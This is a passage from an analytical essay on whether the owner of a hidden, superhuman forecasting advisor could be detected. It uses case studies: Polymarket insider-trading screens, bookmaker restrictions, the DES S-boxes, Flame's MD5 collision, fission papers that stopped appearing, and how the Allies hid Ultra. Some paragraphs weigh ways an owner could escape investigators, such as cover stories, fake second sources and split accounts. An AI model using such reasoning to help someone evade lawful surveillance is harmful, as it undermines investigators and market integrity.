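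Jane Street has appealed for more documents from the regulator, SEBI, including its correspondence with the exchange. The appeal tribunal heard both sides on 21 October 2026 and reserved its decision without naming a date, according to Business Standard's *Jane Street appeal*. The decision will settle only which documents Jane Street may see. No court has yet ruled on whether the firm manipulated the market, and SEBI says the matter is still under investigation.

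### Prediction markets, where anyone can watch

Prediction markets let people trade contracts on events such as elections and military strikes. A "yes" contract pays $1 if the event happens, so a price of 17 cents implies a probability of about 17%. On the international version of Polymarket, one of the two largest platforms, traders can use pseudonyms, but a public blockchain records every trade. Journalists, academics and other traders can search these records.

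*From Iran to Taylor Swift* (Mitts and Ofir, 2026) describes six new accounts that made about $1.2 million in the hours before the US and Israel struck Iran on 28 February 2026. One account, Magamyman, made about $553,000. It placed its first bet 71 minutes before the news broke, when the market price implied a 17% chance of a strike by the end of that day. Winning the bet is weak evidence of informed trading by itself, because a trader certain of the strike would be only about six times as likely to win as one for whom the market's 17% was accurate. The timing, the size of the bet and the account's lack of history make the bet suspicious.

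In a similar case, US prosecutors indicted Gannon Van Dyke, a US Army master sergeant, in April 2026 for allegedly trading on classified information about the operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (2026) calls this the first US federal indictment for insider trading on a prediction market and gives his alleged profit as $409,881 from thirteen trades. Tupikova (2026) reports in *Polymarket Referred Dozens of Its Own Traders to the Justice Department* that he had staked about $33,000. Investigators found him easily because he had used a personal email address, Joshua Mitts notes in Columbia Law School's *Professor Joshua Mitts on Prediction Markets and Informed Trading*. Israel has charged a military reservist and a civilian over bets on its operations in Iran, and US prosecutors have charged a Google engineer with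 trading on company information.

A Polymarket case involving only about $22,000 best shows how investigators tell a leak from skill. Polymarket offers contracts on whether companies will beat analysts' earnings forecasts. OBOZ.UA's *Ставки на Polymarket принесли азартному игроку $22 тыс*, which summarises reporting by The Wall Street Journal, describes a network of 19 linked accounts that bet on 42 such contracts, all concerning clients of the accounting firm KPMG, and lost only once. The same accounts did much worse on companies with other auditors. In *Trading on Violence*, the economist Rajiv Sethi had already pointed to suspicious bets on companies with a common auditor. *KPMG Employee Reportedly Faces Charges Over Polymarket Bets on Audit Clients* (Tupikova, September 2026) covered the expected charges against a KPMG employee.

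The winning streak alone would have been much weaker evidence. According to Gomez-Cram in *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?*, these markets predict the outcome correctly 78% of the time one day before an announcement. Someone who simply backed the favourite each time would get at least 41 of 42 right about once in 2,650 attempts, assuming independent results, and more often if they chose only strong favourites. With so many people betting, a few might do that by luck. But a bettor's success would not depend on who audited the company if it came from luck or from a superhuman reader of company accounts.

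### How well the screens work

Mitts and Ofir also searched Polymarket's records from February 2024 to February 2026, covering more than 93,000 markets and nearly 50,000 accounts. They scored each account's activity in each market on five signals:

- the size of the bet compared with other people's bets
- its size compared with the same trader's other bets
- its profitability
- how close it came to the event
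- how one-sided the trader's position was

Mitts and Ofir flagged 210,718 combinations of account and market. The flagged bets won 69.9% of the time, more than 60 standard deviations above chance, and they estimate the anomalous profit at about $143 million. The win rate is presumably high partly because profitability was one of the signals used to flag bets. There also look to be too many flags for insider trading alone to explain, since they average more than four per account in the study and few people can have confidential knowledge of four separate events.

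Mitts's definition of non-public information helps explain the number. Some traders modeled the 2024 US presidential election state by state and county by county, and he counts their conclusions as non-public information because the rest of the world didn't have them. By that definition, a superhuman advisor's advice is also non-public information, even though nobody leaked it. Mitts and Ofir acknowledge that they can't see what a trader knew, may be picking up coincidences, and can't detect traders who deliberately keep their bets small.

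In another study, Roberto Gomez-Cram and colleagues tried to separate insiders from skilled traders. They examined 1.72 million Polymarket accounts and tested whether each one's profits could have come from choosing sides at random. They classed 3.14% of accounts as skilled and 1,950 as possible insiders, according to *Information Leakage at Population Scale* (2026). Crypto.news reports that the possible insiders had opened their accounts shortly before one event and became inactive after it. According to LeCompte's *Wisdom of a Few?*, the skilled traders made money persistently, although only 44% of them remained skilled when the researchers tested them on new data.

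Nobody knows what share of insiders these methods catch, because nobody knows how many escape. Polymarket's head of investigations, Shana Bautista, says her team of 16 has always been able to identify who was potentially behind the accounts it worked on, but this leaves out accounts that never raised an alert. KJZZ's *Polymarket has investigated 'dozens' of election-related cases* (2026) reports that the system sends her hundreds of alerts a day. At that rate, the team has too few people to investigate them all.

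False positives are also a problem. Just before polls closed in Israel's election on 27 October 2026, more than 600 accounts created on the same day bet on Benjamin Netanyahu and his party. The Straits Times' *Polymarket investigates suspicious trades on Israel election* reports that two data firms flagged the trades and Polymarket is reviewing dozens of the accounts, but that insider trading can be hard to distinguish from original research or luck. Original research such as a private exit poll could lead to the same bets.

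Rivals can act on a suspicion without confirming it. ACDC's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026) describes AI bots that look for signs of insider trading and alert other traders to bet in the same markets. If the bots flagged the account of an advisor's owner, these traders' bets would move the price before the owner had finished buying.

### Bookmakers who didn't need to know why

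Bookmakers show what happens when the observer can refuse to trade. In *Beating the Bookies with Their Own Numbers*, Kaunitz, Zhong and Kreiner (2017) tested a way to make money from football bets without predicting matches themselves. They averaged many bookmakers' odds to estimate the probability of each result, subtracted about five percentage points as a margin, and bet when one bookmaker's odds were high enough to be profitable on average at that lower probability. For example, if the average odds implied a 40% chance, they would use 35% and bet only if a bookmaker offered more than 2.86 times the stake.

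The method returned 3.5% on 56,435 bets in a ten-year historical simulation. The researchers then bet their own money for five months and made $957.50 on 265 bets, mostly of $50. Within months, bookmakers began to lower the stakes they would accept from the researchers and to hold some bets for manual inspection.

The live profit was too small to justify a confident accusation. At typical odds for these bets, luck alone would move the total by around $900 in either direction, so a bettor with no edge would have done as well about one time in six. The bookmakers were probably reacting to the bets themselves. An account that keeps taking the one price out of line with the rest of the market looks dangerous before any match has been played. A bookmaker loses little by restricting the wrong customer, so it can act on evidence that would be useless to a prosecutor.

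### A superhuman forecaster under surveillance

An advisor might forecast elections, earnings and wars better than anyone else without using confidential information. If its owner traded on many subjects, well before the news and in steady amounts, most of Mitts and Ofir's signals would not flag the account. The account would be unusually profitable, but it would have a long history and its gains would not depend on any single event. Gomez-Cram and colleagues would probably class it as skilled, along with about 54,000 other accounts.

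The account would become more conspicuous as the owner used the advisor more fully. A forecaster who suddenly becomes certain of an outcome, which may happen only shortly before the event, has good reason to bet far more than usual, and insiders behave the same way. Polymarket is also small for an owner with large ambitions. Mitts and Ofir estimate that all flagged accounts together made only $143 million in anomalous profit over two years. Stock and bond markets can absorb much more money, but in the United States FINRA and the SEC watch them.

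If FINRA flagged the account, its investigators would look for someone who could have tipped off the owner. They would find nobody, and trading on one's own analysis of public information is generally legal in the United States. Finding nobody would still make an advisor more likely. In the earlier example, inside information was a hundred times as likely as an advisor. If an investigation of this kind would uncover 90% of leaks, finding none would reduce that ratio to ten to one. Ordinary human skill would also become more likely, and an investigator would almost certainly settle on that explanation, since it is enough to close the case without assuming a secret advisor.

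A foreign government or a competitor usually can't see the trading records of the advisor's owner. It would have to rely on published returns, gossip and former employees, and might know no more about the owner than Renaissance's competitors knew about Medallion. The owner's own government could combine the records with other evidence if one agency thought to request them from another.

Splitting the money among many accounts might make each one look ordinary, but investigators know how to find linked accounts. The KPMG trades came from 19 accounts, and money moved repeatedly between them. An honest forecaster has no obvious need for so many accounts, so an owner who used them to hide a legal advantage would look more like a criminal than one who traded openly.

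## Scientific and technical advances that reveal hidden knowledge

A rival who sees a profitable trade learns almost nothing about the reasoning behind it. A new cipher, drug or engine reveals more, because the rival can analyze it and ask whether anyone could have built it from published knowledge. Secret knowledge can show when a product is better than public knowledge can explain, when someone exposes a secret technique by using it, or when researchers suddenly stop publishing on a subject.

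### The tables in the DES cipher

The Data Encryption Standard (DES) was an American cipher for civilian use, such as protecting messages between cash machines and banks. IBM designed it around 1974 with advice from the National Security Agency (NSA), the US codebreaking agency, and the government made it a national standard in 1977. It scrambles text in blocks of 64 bits, over 16 rounds, using a secret 56-bit key. Each round combines half the block with part of the key and passes the result through eight lookup tables called S-boxes, which replace every six bits with four. Without these tables, the cipher would be easy to break because the rest of it is so regular.

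The government published the S-boxes, but nobody explained how IBM had chosen their numbers. Many outsiders suspected a "trap door", a hidden weakness that would let the NSA read everyone's messages. This was plausible because the agency had pressed IBM to accept a 48-bit key, which would have been much easier to guess. In 1976 a group including the Stanford cryptographers Martin Hellman and Whitfield Diffie recovered several of the design rules by studying the tables. They could tell that the numbers followed a pattern but not what it was for.

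The pattern was a defence against a method of attack called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker has the cipher encrypt two messages that differ in a known way, and follows the difference between them from round to round. Suppose *a* and *b* are matching bits from the two messages and *k* is a bit of the key. The cipher combines each message bit with the key bit by an operation written ⊕, which gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they match. The difference between the two results is

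(a ⊕ k) ⊕ (b ⊕ k) = a ⊕ b

The key cancels out, so the attacker knows the difference going into an S-box without knowing the key. Each S-box turns some input differences into particular output differences unusually often. An attacker who finds a likely chain of differences through the whole cipher can use it to work out the key.

In *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems* (1990), the Israeli cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir used differential cryptanalysis to break DES reduced to eight rounds in a few minutes on a personal computer. They could break a 15-round version faster than by trying every key. But the full cipher resisted the attack far better than it would have with random tables, and they pointed out the crucial role of its unpublished design rules.

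Coppersmith, a member of the IBM team, then explained why in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994). He wrote that by 1974 the designers knew about differential cryptanalysis, which they called the "T attack", and had chosen the S-boxes to resist it. After discussions with the NSA, they kept their reasons secret, because explaining the S-boxes would have revealed the attack, which worked against many other ciphers, and would have reduced the United States' lead over other countries in cryptography.

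Coppersmith was defending his own work and admits to strong opinions about it, but anyone can check his account against the tables. The attacker's most promising chain of differences survives each pair of rounds with probability

7/32 × 4/32 × 5/32 ≈ 1/234

The chain of differences has to survive six pairs of rounds, which happens about once in 234⁶, or 160 trillion, attempts. Biham and Shamir's best attack on full DES needs roughly that many messages, all encrypted on a machine that holds the victim's key. IBM's designers had written a rule specifically to keep this probability low, 16 years before anyone outside published the method. The only evidence for why the designers stayed silent is the word of the people involved, since the cipher's tables can't prove it.

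Outsiders therefore had evidence of the hidden knowledge from the start, but could interpret it only after making the same discovery themselves. They would have recognised the advantage of a faster aircraft immediately, but a cipher strengthened against an unknown attack just looked odd, and people who noticed the oddity suspected a weakness. The owner of an advisor might similarly sell products with precautions against dangers nobody else had thought of, and rivals could study them for years without understanding why the precautions were there.

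The same tables also show the limits of what IBM knew. In the early 1990s the Japanese cryptographer Mitsuru Matsui developed a stronger attack, linear cryptanalysis. Coppersmith recalled that the team's criteria did not include the rule that would have protected best against it. One would expect such a gap from good human designers who were ahead on one problem. A 1970s product that resisted every attack discovered over the next 40 years would be much harder to explain.

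### Flame and the missing certificate

Security researchers discovered the espionage software Flame in May 2012, mostly on computers in Iran and elsewhere in the Middle East. Unnamed officials told the Washington Post that the United States and Israel had built it together. It spread across local networks by posing as a Windows security update, which required a signature that appeared to be Microsoft's.

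Digital signatures usually cover a short fingerprint of a file, called a hash, instead of the file itself. One of Microsoft's licensing services still used an old hash function called MD5, which reduces a file of any length to 128 bits. In a chosen-prefix collision attack, an attacker adds calculated filler to two different documents so that both have the same hash. Flame's makers got the service to sign a harmless-looking certificate, then copied the signature to a malicious one with the same hash.

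Marc Stevens, a cryptographer at CWI, a research institute in Amsterdam, had published an attack of this kind with colleagues in 2007 and released software for it in June 2009. He assumed at first that Flame's makers had used it. He could check only the malicious certificate, because its harmless counterpart had disappeared.

In *Counter-cryptanalysis* (2013), Stevens explains how he recovered the relevant part of the twin. MD5 processes a file in blocks, each in 64 steps. Published attacks use only a few kinds of difference between the two files, and at some step in the middle, the calculations for the two files either agree completely or differ in one known way. An analyst with one file can therefore guess the difference between the blocks, apply it to the middle of the calculation, and work backwards to the start and forwards to the end. If both files then give the same result, the guess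 was right. There were 222 combinations to try, and the chance that an innocent block would pass for any of them was a negligible 222 or so in 2¹²⁸.

Stevens's program found four colliding blocks in the Flame certificate in 0.03 seconds. It also reconstructed how the differences had passed through each block, and these paths matched none of the published methods. For example, at one early step all 32 bits differed in each of the four blocks. This did not help the search for a collision, so Stevens inferred that the attackers had constructed the paths by a different method, for which such a choice was convenient.

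He also estimated when they had developed it. The certificate was valid from 19 February 2010, when his own software had already been free to download for months. The attackers would have had little reason to write a new attack once they could download his software, so he guessed that they had started between 2007 and June 2009.

CWI announced that Flame's design had required "world-class cryptanalysis". Fillinger and Stevens, in *Reverse-engineering of the cryptanalytic attack used in the Flame super-malware* (2015), later worked out most of the attack from the same certificate. The closest match they found would take about 40,000 hours on a single processor core, roughly 27 times as much computation as the best published attack. Flame's makers clearly had expertise, but several parts of their method were worse than the public version, and nothing in it was better. Their attack was still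 different from the published one, which shows that somebody had been working in private.

When a technical advance doesn't come from better mathematics, it usually comes from more computing power. Alexander Sotirov, who had worked with Stevens on an earlier attack, asked in his slides *analyzing the md5 collision in flame* whether Flame's makers had a much faster algorithm or just a larger cluster of computers. The reconstruction suggests they had the larger cluster. An anonymous reviewer of Fillinger and Stevens added that the makers' computing power must have been limited, because with nearly 50,000 times as much computation they could have found a collision by a general search, without any new mathematics. A rival who suspects a hidden advisor would want to make the same comparison, because a brilliant design might have come from an ordinary search on a huge scale.

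The cryptographer Matt Blaze, quoted in Network Computing at the time, was surprised that an intelligence agency would risk exposing a new technique by putting it in malware. Fillinger and Stevens suggest that the risk may have looked small because nobody had publicly shown that one half of a collision could reveal the attack. They also suggest that the malware's makers could have used the free public software if they were worried about exposure. An advisor's owner could likewise use a public method whenever one would work. If only the advisor's method works, the owner has to guess what analysts will be able to learn from it years later.

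### The papers that stopped appearing

Physicists learned in January 1939 that uranium atoms can split, a process called fission. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, feared it would give Hitler an atomic bomb. Weart, in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), describes Szilard's attempt that spring to stop publication of fission research. Under the plan, physicists would still send their papers to journals, to record who had made each discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would share the manuscripts privately.

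The plan nearly worked, but it failed in April when Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris, which doubted that everyone would comply, published its results. The team's estimate that each fission released three to four neutrons helped persuade scientists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments. In June 1940 another physicist, Gregory Breit, asked American journals to send him papers on fission before printing them. Within weeks, his committee was withholding everything it considered sensitive.

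In 1940 the Soviet physicists Georgy Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium sometimes splits by itself. American physicists could have been expected to discuss such an important finding, and Flerov noticed that they didn't. The American physicist Herbert York, quoted by the bookseller JF Ptak Science Books, wrote that this lack of a response helped to convince the Soviets that the Americans were developing a bomb.

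By 1942 Flerov was in the armed forces. According to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, he came across recent foreign journals and saw that they no longer carried articles on nuclear subjects. He concluded that Western scientists were secretly building a weapon, and wrote to Stalin urging that Soviet research resume.

Chance is easy to rule out in a case like this. If a field averages four papers a month, published at random, the probability of three months with none is e⁻¹², or about six in a million. A more serious possibility was that physicists might have left uranium for radar or other urgent war work. Flerov had reason to doubt that all of them had dropped it, because he had studied chain reactions himself and knew how promising the subject had looked when the papers stopped.

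Flerov's inference was correct, but its effect is uncertain. The Nuclear Museum's *Georgy Flerov* says it is unclear whether Stalin ever saw the letter. Flerov returned to nuclear research in 1943, after Soviet intelligence had confirmed the Western work. If a government has spies, it may best use a suspicious silence to decide where they should look.

The physicists' silence gave away the existence of their work but hid its most valuable details, which Flerov couldn't infer. In 1940 Enrico Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, so a nuclear reactor could use it to slow neutrons and keep the chain reaction going. Szilard wanted the figure kept secret. Fermi lost his temper, but a senior colleague persuaded him to withhold it. German scientists then measured carbon's absorption wrongly and turned to a rare form of hydrogen that they could never get enough of.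 Weart thinks that publishing the figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

A company whose researchers stopped publishing when its advisor overtook them would leave a similar gap. An owner that had never published, or whose staff kept producing papers of the usual quality, would leave no gap. Breit's committee let through papers it thought harmless, but evidently too few to make the field look normal to Flerov.

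### GCHQ's unused discovery

GCHQ, the British codebreaking agency, hid a major discovery for much longer. In 1970 one of its mathematicians, James Ellis, showed that two people could in principle exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a secret key, an idea now called public-key cryptography. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973, and Malcolm Williamson found another in 1974.

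Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman independently published the idea of public-key cryptography in 1976. In 1977, Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman published essentially the same method that Clifford Cocks had developed at GCHQ. GCHQ did not announce its work until December 1997.

Outsiders had nothing to examine, because GCHQ had not released a product based on the discovery or used it in any operation that left an example behind. Its mathematicians had not been publishing on the subject, so nobody noticed them stop. But by 1997 the discovery had been public for two decades, and only the identity of its first discoverers was still secret. The agency got almost no practical benefit from its lead, while others built an industry on the idea. An owner who never used the advisor's best answers could probably hide them as well as GCHQ hid its discovery, but would benefit about as little.

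### When several people make the same discovery

GCHQ's experience also shows that a discovery is often weak evidence of hidden help, because several people may be about to make it. In March 1939, two groups at Columbia University and one in Paris independently found that fission releases neutrons. Over the following year, scientists in the United States, France, Germany and the Soviet Union privately worked out that a nuclear reactor was possible. The Wilson Center's *Conclusion of the Radium Institute of the Academy of Sciences* concerns a bomb design by physicists at a Ukrainian institute, who didn't know that people in the West were secretly working on similar ideas.

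A team that publishes a few months before its competitors needs no special explanation. A 16-year lead, like IBM's in differential cryptanalysis, is much more surprising, but rivals can measure it only after they catch up. The owner of an advisor would be safest with advances that others were about to make, but those would soon stop being an advantage.

Coming first in many fields is harder to explain than coming first in one. If five equally good teams compete in each of ten unrelated fields, an organisation with a team in every field has about a one in ten million chance of coming first in all ten. Better staff could explain its success in some fields, but few organisations are the best at everything, so a rival should pay more attention to the range of an owner's discoveries than to any single one.

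### Discoveries that AI companies announce

Public AI systems have made some of this success less surprising. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts in an announcement called *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. They came from the unreleased model behind OpenAI's September claim about the equations that describe fluid flow. Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* reports OpenAI's warning that the manuscripts without Lean proofs could contain errors.

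OpenAI showed its machine's answers without handing over the machine, which is roughly what Yampolskiy's inventor wanted to do. OpenAI's demonstration is weaker than the inventor's in one respect, because OpenAI chose which results to publish.

Without the announcement, the same papers would have been very conspicuous. A team of 20 mathematicians who each write four papers a year would need nine years to produce 722. If such a team had secretly owned the model, it could have mixed the machine's papers with its own and merely doubled its output, but releasing them all would still have taken nine years. Other mathematicians would have proved some of the results in the meantime. The team could have finished much sooner by publishing only the best papers, but experts would have read those most closely, and a small group that solved famous problems in several branches of mathematics would have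 had to explain how.

Unusual success is easier to explain now that everyone knows AI can do mathematics. A rival who sees a very productive team will first assume that it uses a commercial model. Such models make a hidden one more plausible, which raises the prior odds of a secret advisor, but they also offer another explanation for the team's results, which lowers the likelihood ratio. Suppose a rival once thought that one team in 10,000 had a secret advisor, and saw results that were 1,000 times more probable with an advisor than without. The posterior odds would have been about 1 to 10. If public models can now produce nearly the same results, the likelihood ratio might drop to 2. Even if the rival now suspects one team in 100, the posterior odds are only about 1 to 50, so the team looks less suspicious than before.

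A rival can also test this baseline by giving the strongest public model the same problem. If the model solves it in an afternoon, the team's success is almost no evidence of a secret advisor, but if the model fails after many attempts, the success is still worth investigating. Nobody could have run such a test on the DES tables in 1977. The test works less well while companies hold back their best models, because a team might have legitimate private access to one. A rival who tests only public models will then underestimate what that team can do without a secret advisor.

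People can find it hard to agree on what an AI contributed, even when they all know it was involved. In September 2026, Reuters reported in *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* that Anthropic credited its model with helping to make a biological discovery. The New York Times then asked how much credit Claude deserved, in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* A group in Copenhagen says it had already studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude.

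In that dispute, the company openly claimed credit for its AI, and the scientists could describe their earlier work. A rival looking at a finished paper from a secretive laboratory would have neither advantage, but could ask for the notebooks, failed experiments and drafts that four years of research normally leave behind. Their absence would be more suspicious than the discovery itself, so an owner who wanted to present the advisor's work as human would also have to account for those years.

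## Codebreaking in war and diplomacy

A laboratory can delay a discovery that would look suspicious, but a government at war has less choice. People may die if it holds back secret knowledge, and if it uses that knowledge, the enemy has losses to investigate. Britain, and later the United States, faced this problem for most of the Second World War. Codebreakers at Bletchley Park, a country house north of London, read thousands of messages that German forces had enciphered on the Enigma, a machine that scrambled text with rotors and plugged cables. The Allies called this intelligence Ultra.

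Ultra is the fullest test of whether an enemy can infer a secret source from its effects. According to Ratcliff's *Delusions of Intelligence*, it influenced nearly every major battle in the western theatre, and by 1945 the codebreakers had broken more than 200 separate key networks. The German navy investigated its losses several times but kept using Enigma. Many former German officers trusted the machine until 1974, when a book published in Britain revealed that the Allies had broken it.

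### How the Allies protected Ultra

Very few people knew where the information came from. Bletchley Park sent summaries to commanders in the field through Special Liaison Units, small teams attached to major headquarters. Their officers held low ranks so that nobody would wonder about them. An officer handed the summary to the commander, stayed while he read it, then took it back and destroyed it. Often only the commander and one or two deputies knew the source. They were not allowed to repeat the message by radio or go anywhere the enemy might capture them. Early reports were credited to an invented spy called Boniface, which misled even their British readers.

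Ratcliff explains that the Allies also barred commanders from using Ultra unless the same information might have come from a second source, such as a prisoner's interrogation or direction-finding. Direction-finding locates a radio transmitter by taking bearings on its signal from several places.

If the Allies had no second source, they could create one. In the Mediterranean, decrypts often gave the routes of convoys carrying supplies to the German and Italian armies in North Africa. Before attacking, the British sent a reconnaissance aircraft to fly where the ships' crews would see it. They also sent flights to empty stretches of sea, because their own airmen might have noticed if every search had succeeded. Meyer judges in *Der Fall WICHER*, a study for the US National Security Agency, that aircraft sightings gave Allied attacks fairly good cover.

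Sometimes there was no time to send a reconnaissance flight as cover. In one often-told case, the British sank a convoy from Naples without being seen first, then radioed congratulations to a non-existent agent there, hoping the Germans would read the message. It isn't certain that they read it or believed it.

Commanders sometimes broke the rules for using Ultra. According to an unsigned article on Weapons and Warfare, Churchill threatened to withhold it unless they used it "only on great occasions or when thoroughly camouflaged".

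Delays in Ultra helped to hide it. The German navy changed its Enigma settings every day, so the codebreakers had to start again each time. Beesly, Rohwer and Knowles (1977), in *Ultra and the Battle of the Atlantic*, put the delay in reading U-boat messages at up to ten days in the first five months of 1943, and at three weeks that July. Information more than 48 hours old was usually too late to steer a convoy past a line of submarines. U-boats therefore kept finding convoys, which made the Allied record look less suspicious than if every convoy had escaped. An advisor that always answered in time would not help to hide itself in this way.

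### The inquiry of October 1941

Admiral Karl Dönitz commanded the U-boats by radio and worried about his ciphers more than the specialists did. By September 1941 the British could read his messages about 41 hours after he sent them, and by October they had cut the delay to 26 hours. As convoys began to slip past his patrol lines, Dönitz asked the Naval War Staff whether the enemy had the code. The staff told him this was out of the question. Then a British submarine surprised two U-boats at a remote refuelling point in the Cape Verde Islands. Dönitz replied that either the ciphers were compromised or there was a traitor.

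The staff finished a full investigation on 24 October. A digest of the historian Timothy Mulligan's research, published by the Naval Submarine League, describes the four cases the staff considered.

| What the Germans noticed | How the inquiry explained it |
|---|---|
| An intercepted British message gave a surprisingly good picture of U-boats heading into the South Atlantic | The boats had used their radios earlier, west of Spain, and one had sunk a tanker on the way |
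| A British submarine appeared at the Cape Verde refuelling point | A real trap would have involved more than one submarine, so it was probably scouting |
| The British had captured a supply ship and a U-boat | Both crews had had time to destroy the most important code books |
| British orders for shipping near St Paul Rocks, in mid-Atlantic, seemed to reflect knowledge of U-boat patrols | The British had combined sightings, reconnaissance and direction-finding with good staff work |

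Each explanation was reasonable, but the inquiry looked for the most likely cause of each incident separately. Suppose each of the three incidents suggesting foreknowledge was only three times as likely if the British were reading Enigma as if they were not. If the incidents were independent, they would multiply the odds that the British were reading Enigma by 27. The true factor might have been smaller, because excellent direction-finding could explain more than one incident. Even so, an investigator who accepts a plausible innocent explanation for each event can miss a pattern that appears only when the events are considered together.

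The British also benefited from attacking badly. They had sent one submarine to the Cape Verde Islands and it sank neither U-boat, so the German staff took the attack as evidence that the British hadn't known the U-boats would be there.

The inquiry cleared Enigma but contributed to the Allies' worst loss of access. The investigators worried about traitors and captured documents, so they wanted fewer offices to receive U-boat messages and saw a planned move to a new cipher, Triton, as more urgent. At the start of February 1942, the Atlantic U-boats began using Triton on an Enigma with a fourth rotor. The Allies couldn't read it until December.

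This ten-month interruption also gave Dönitz a natural experiment. If sinkings rose as soon as he changed the cipher, the old one had probably been broken. But the United States had just entered the war, and the U-boats were doing well against poorly defended ships along its coast. Beesly and colleagues say that American unpreparedness was only one reason for German success in early 1942, but it was enough to explain that success to the Germans.

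### The U-boat refuelling points

Some U-boats were tankers that refueled others far out in the Atlantic. Decrypts sometimes gave the time and place of these meetings, so the Allies could sink the tanker and shorten the voyages of every boat that depended on it. But the meetings took place in empty ocean, so it would be hard to explain why the Allies kept finding them.

The American navy wanted to use Ultra decrypts to attack German submarines. In spring 1943 the head of the Royal Navy, Admiral Dudley Pound, objected that shipping losses might rise by 50 to 100% if the decrypts stopped, according to a quotation in Weapons and Warfare. His objection became much weaker in late May, when Dönitz withdrew most of his submarines from the North Atlantic after heavy losses. The convoys then had less need of Ultra for protection, so the Americans could take more risks in using it to attack.

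That summer the Allies sank nine of the twelve U-boats serving as tankers. Historians disagree about how much of this was due to Ultra. Chris Intel Corner's *WWII Myths* (2012) quotes the naval historian Clay Blair, who calls it a myth that the Allies wiped out the tanker force by acting on naval decrypts. A wartime US Navy history, *German Fears of the Compromise of Their Naval Cipher*, says the Allies used decrypts against the tankers' meetings with other U-boats, and knew the location of one in August three days in advance. If Blair is right, ordinary patrols found many of the tankers, so the Germans had good reason to blame patrols for the losses.

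Meyer reports that the Germans reviewed the refuelling meetings and found that Allied forces had visited every one between 3 and 11 August 1943. That same month, an agent in Washington warned that the Americans were reading orders to U-boats. The Naval War Staff wrote in its diary that this was very improbable but that another check was under way. The navy left the question unresolved and went on blaming radar and treason.

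The crisis came in March 1944, after the Allies sank two German supply ships, the *Charlotte Schliemann* and the *Brake*, within a month in remote parts of the Indian Ocean. A U-boat captain who saw the second sinking radioed that the meetings with supply ships had presumably been "systematically compromised". Within 48 hours, U-boat headquarters began sending emergency cipher settings based on the names of crew members.

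American codebreakers then went through the records to see what the Germans might have noticed. U-boats had reported Allied forces at 21 of 48 major meetings between September 1943 and March 1944. How suspicious this looked depended on how many Allied patrols the Germans expected to meet by chance. If patrols normally disturbed one meeting in five, and the meetings were independent, 21 or more disturbances would happen about once in 6,000 such series. If patrols normally disturbed two in five, it would happen about a third of the time. The German command believed that Allied patrols were nearly everywhere, so the Atlantic figures were not alarming. The Indian Ocean sinkings were more worrying because few patrols went there.

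German headquarters eventually decided that direction-finding, radar and stray signals from the U-boats' receivers could explain the sinkings. Its emergency cipher settings would have stopped an enemy with stolen keys, but not one who worked them out mathematically.

Later in the war, the Germans took a more effective measure and began giving individual U-boats their own ciphers. Breaking each one took as much work as breaking a new month of ordinary Enigma traffic, and the Allies broke only two, in April 1945. The Germans probably adopted these ciphers because they feared the Allies would capture a machine, so they had again mistaken the cause of the problem but chosen a measure that worked.

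### Admiral Yamamoto's timetable

In April 1943 American codebreakers read a Japanese message with the schedule for Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto's visit to bases in the Solomon Islands. Yamamoto commanded Japan's Combined Fleet and had planned the attack on Pearl Harbor. His aircraft would come barely within range of American fighters on Guadalcanal.

Admiral Chester Nimitz, the American commander in the Pacific, had to decide whether killing Admiral Yamamoto was worth the risk of revealing that the United States was reading Japanese naval codes. Decrypted messages had warned him of the Japanese plan at Midway a year earlier, and might warn him of others. When he asked whether Japan had anyone as good to replace Yamamoto, his intelligence officer said it didn't, and Nimitz approved the attack. On 18 April 1943, 16 fighters flew more than 400 miles, low over the sea, and met Yamamoto's aircraft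 almost exactly on time.

The Americans spread a story that coastwatchers, Allied observers hidden on the islands, had seen the admiral board his plane. Afterwards they flew more fighters to the area to make the interception look routine. Gossip about the codebreaking still spread among American servicemen. Some Japanese officers suspected an ambush, but their navy kept its main code system, and the Americans went on reading it.

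A chance meeting at that place and minute was extremely unlikely, so the Japanese had strong evidence that somebody had known the timetable. But the message had gone to several bases, and a spy, a coastwatcher or a carelessly sent local signal could have revealed the timetable. The ambush was also a single event. If American fighters had caught three more admirals the same way that spring, a coastwatcher would have been a much less convincing explanation.

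### Was Coventry sacrificed?

The best-known story about protecting Ultra is probably false. On the night of 14 November 1940, German bombers destroyed much of Coventry and killed more than 500 people. In *The Ultra Secret*, the 1974 book that made the codebreaking public, the former intelligence officer Frederick Winterbotham wrote that the city's name had appeared in a decrypt that afternoon. By his account, Churchill knew in time to evacuate Coventry but chose not to, because an evacuation might have shown the Germans that Britain was reading their messages.

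Other evidence contradicts him. Decrypts had revealed that a large raid called Moonlight Sonata was coming, but they referred to the targets by code words that British intelligence didn't connect with Coventry. Air Ministry officials thought London and the south-east were more likely targets. Churchill had set out for the country that day, but turned back because he expected the attack to fall on London. The RAF also carried out its plan against the raid by bombing German airfields, sending up fighters and trying to jam the radio beams that guided the bombers. The jamming failed partly because the equipment was on the wrong setting.

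Protecting Ultra wouldn't have required sacrificing Coventry anyway. A captured German airman had spoken of a coming attack on Coventry and Birmingham, and the British could detect the German navigation beams themselves. Either would have met the second-source rule if the government had wanted to issue a warning. Coventry is therefore poor evidence that officials let people die to protect Ultra, though they may have done so elsewhere.

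### Japan's instructions in Washington, 1921–22

Decrypts can also help in negotiations, as Britain showed in 1917 with the Zimmermann telegram. In November 1921, nine countries met in Washington to discuss naval disarmament and the Pacific. The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, proposed that Japan have six tons of battleships for every ten held by the United States or Britain, but Japan wanted seven.

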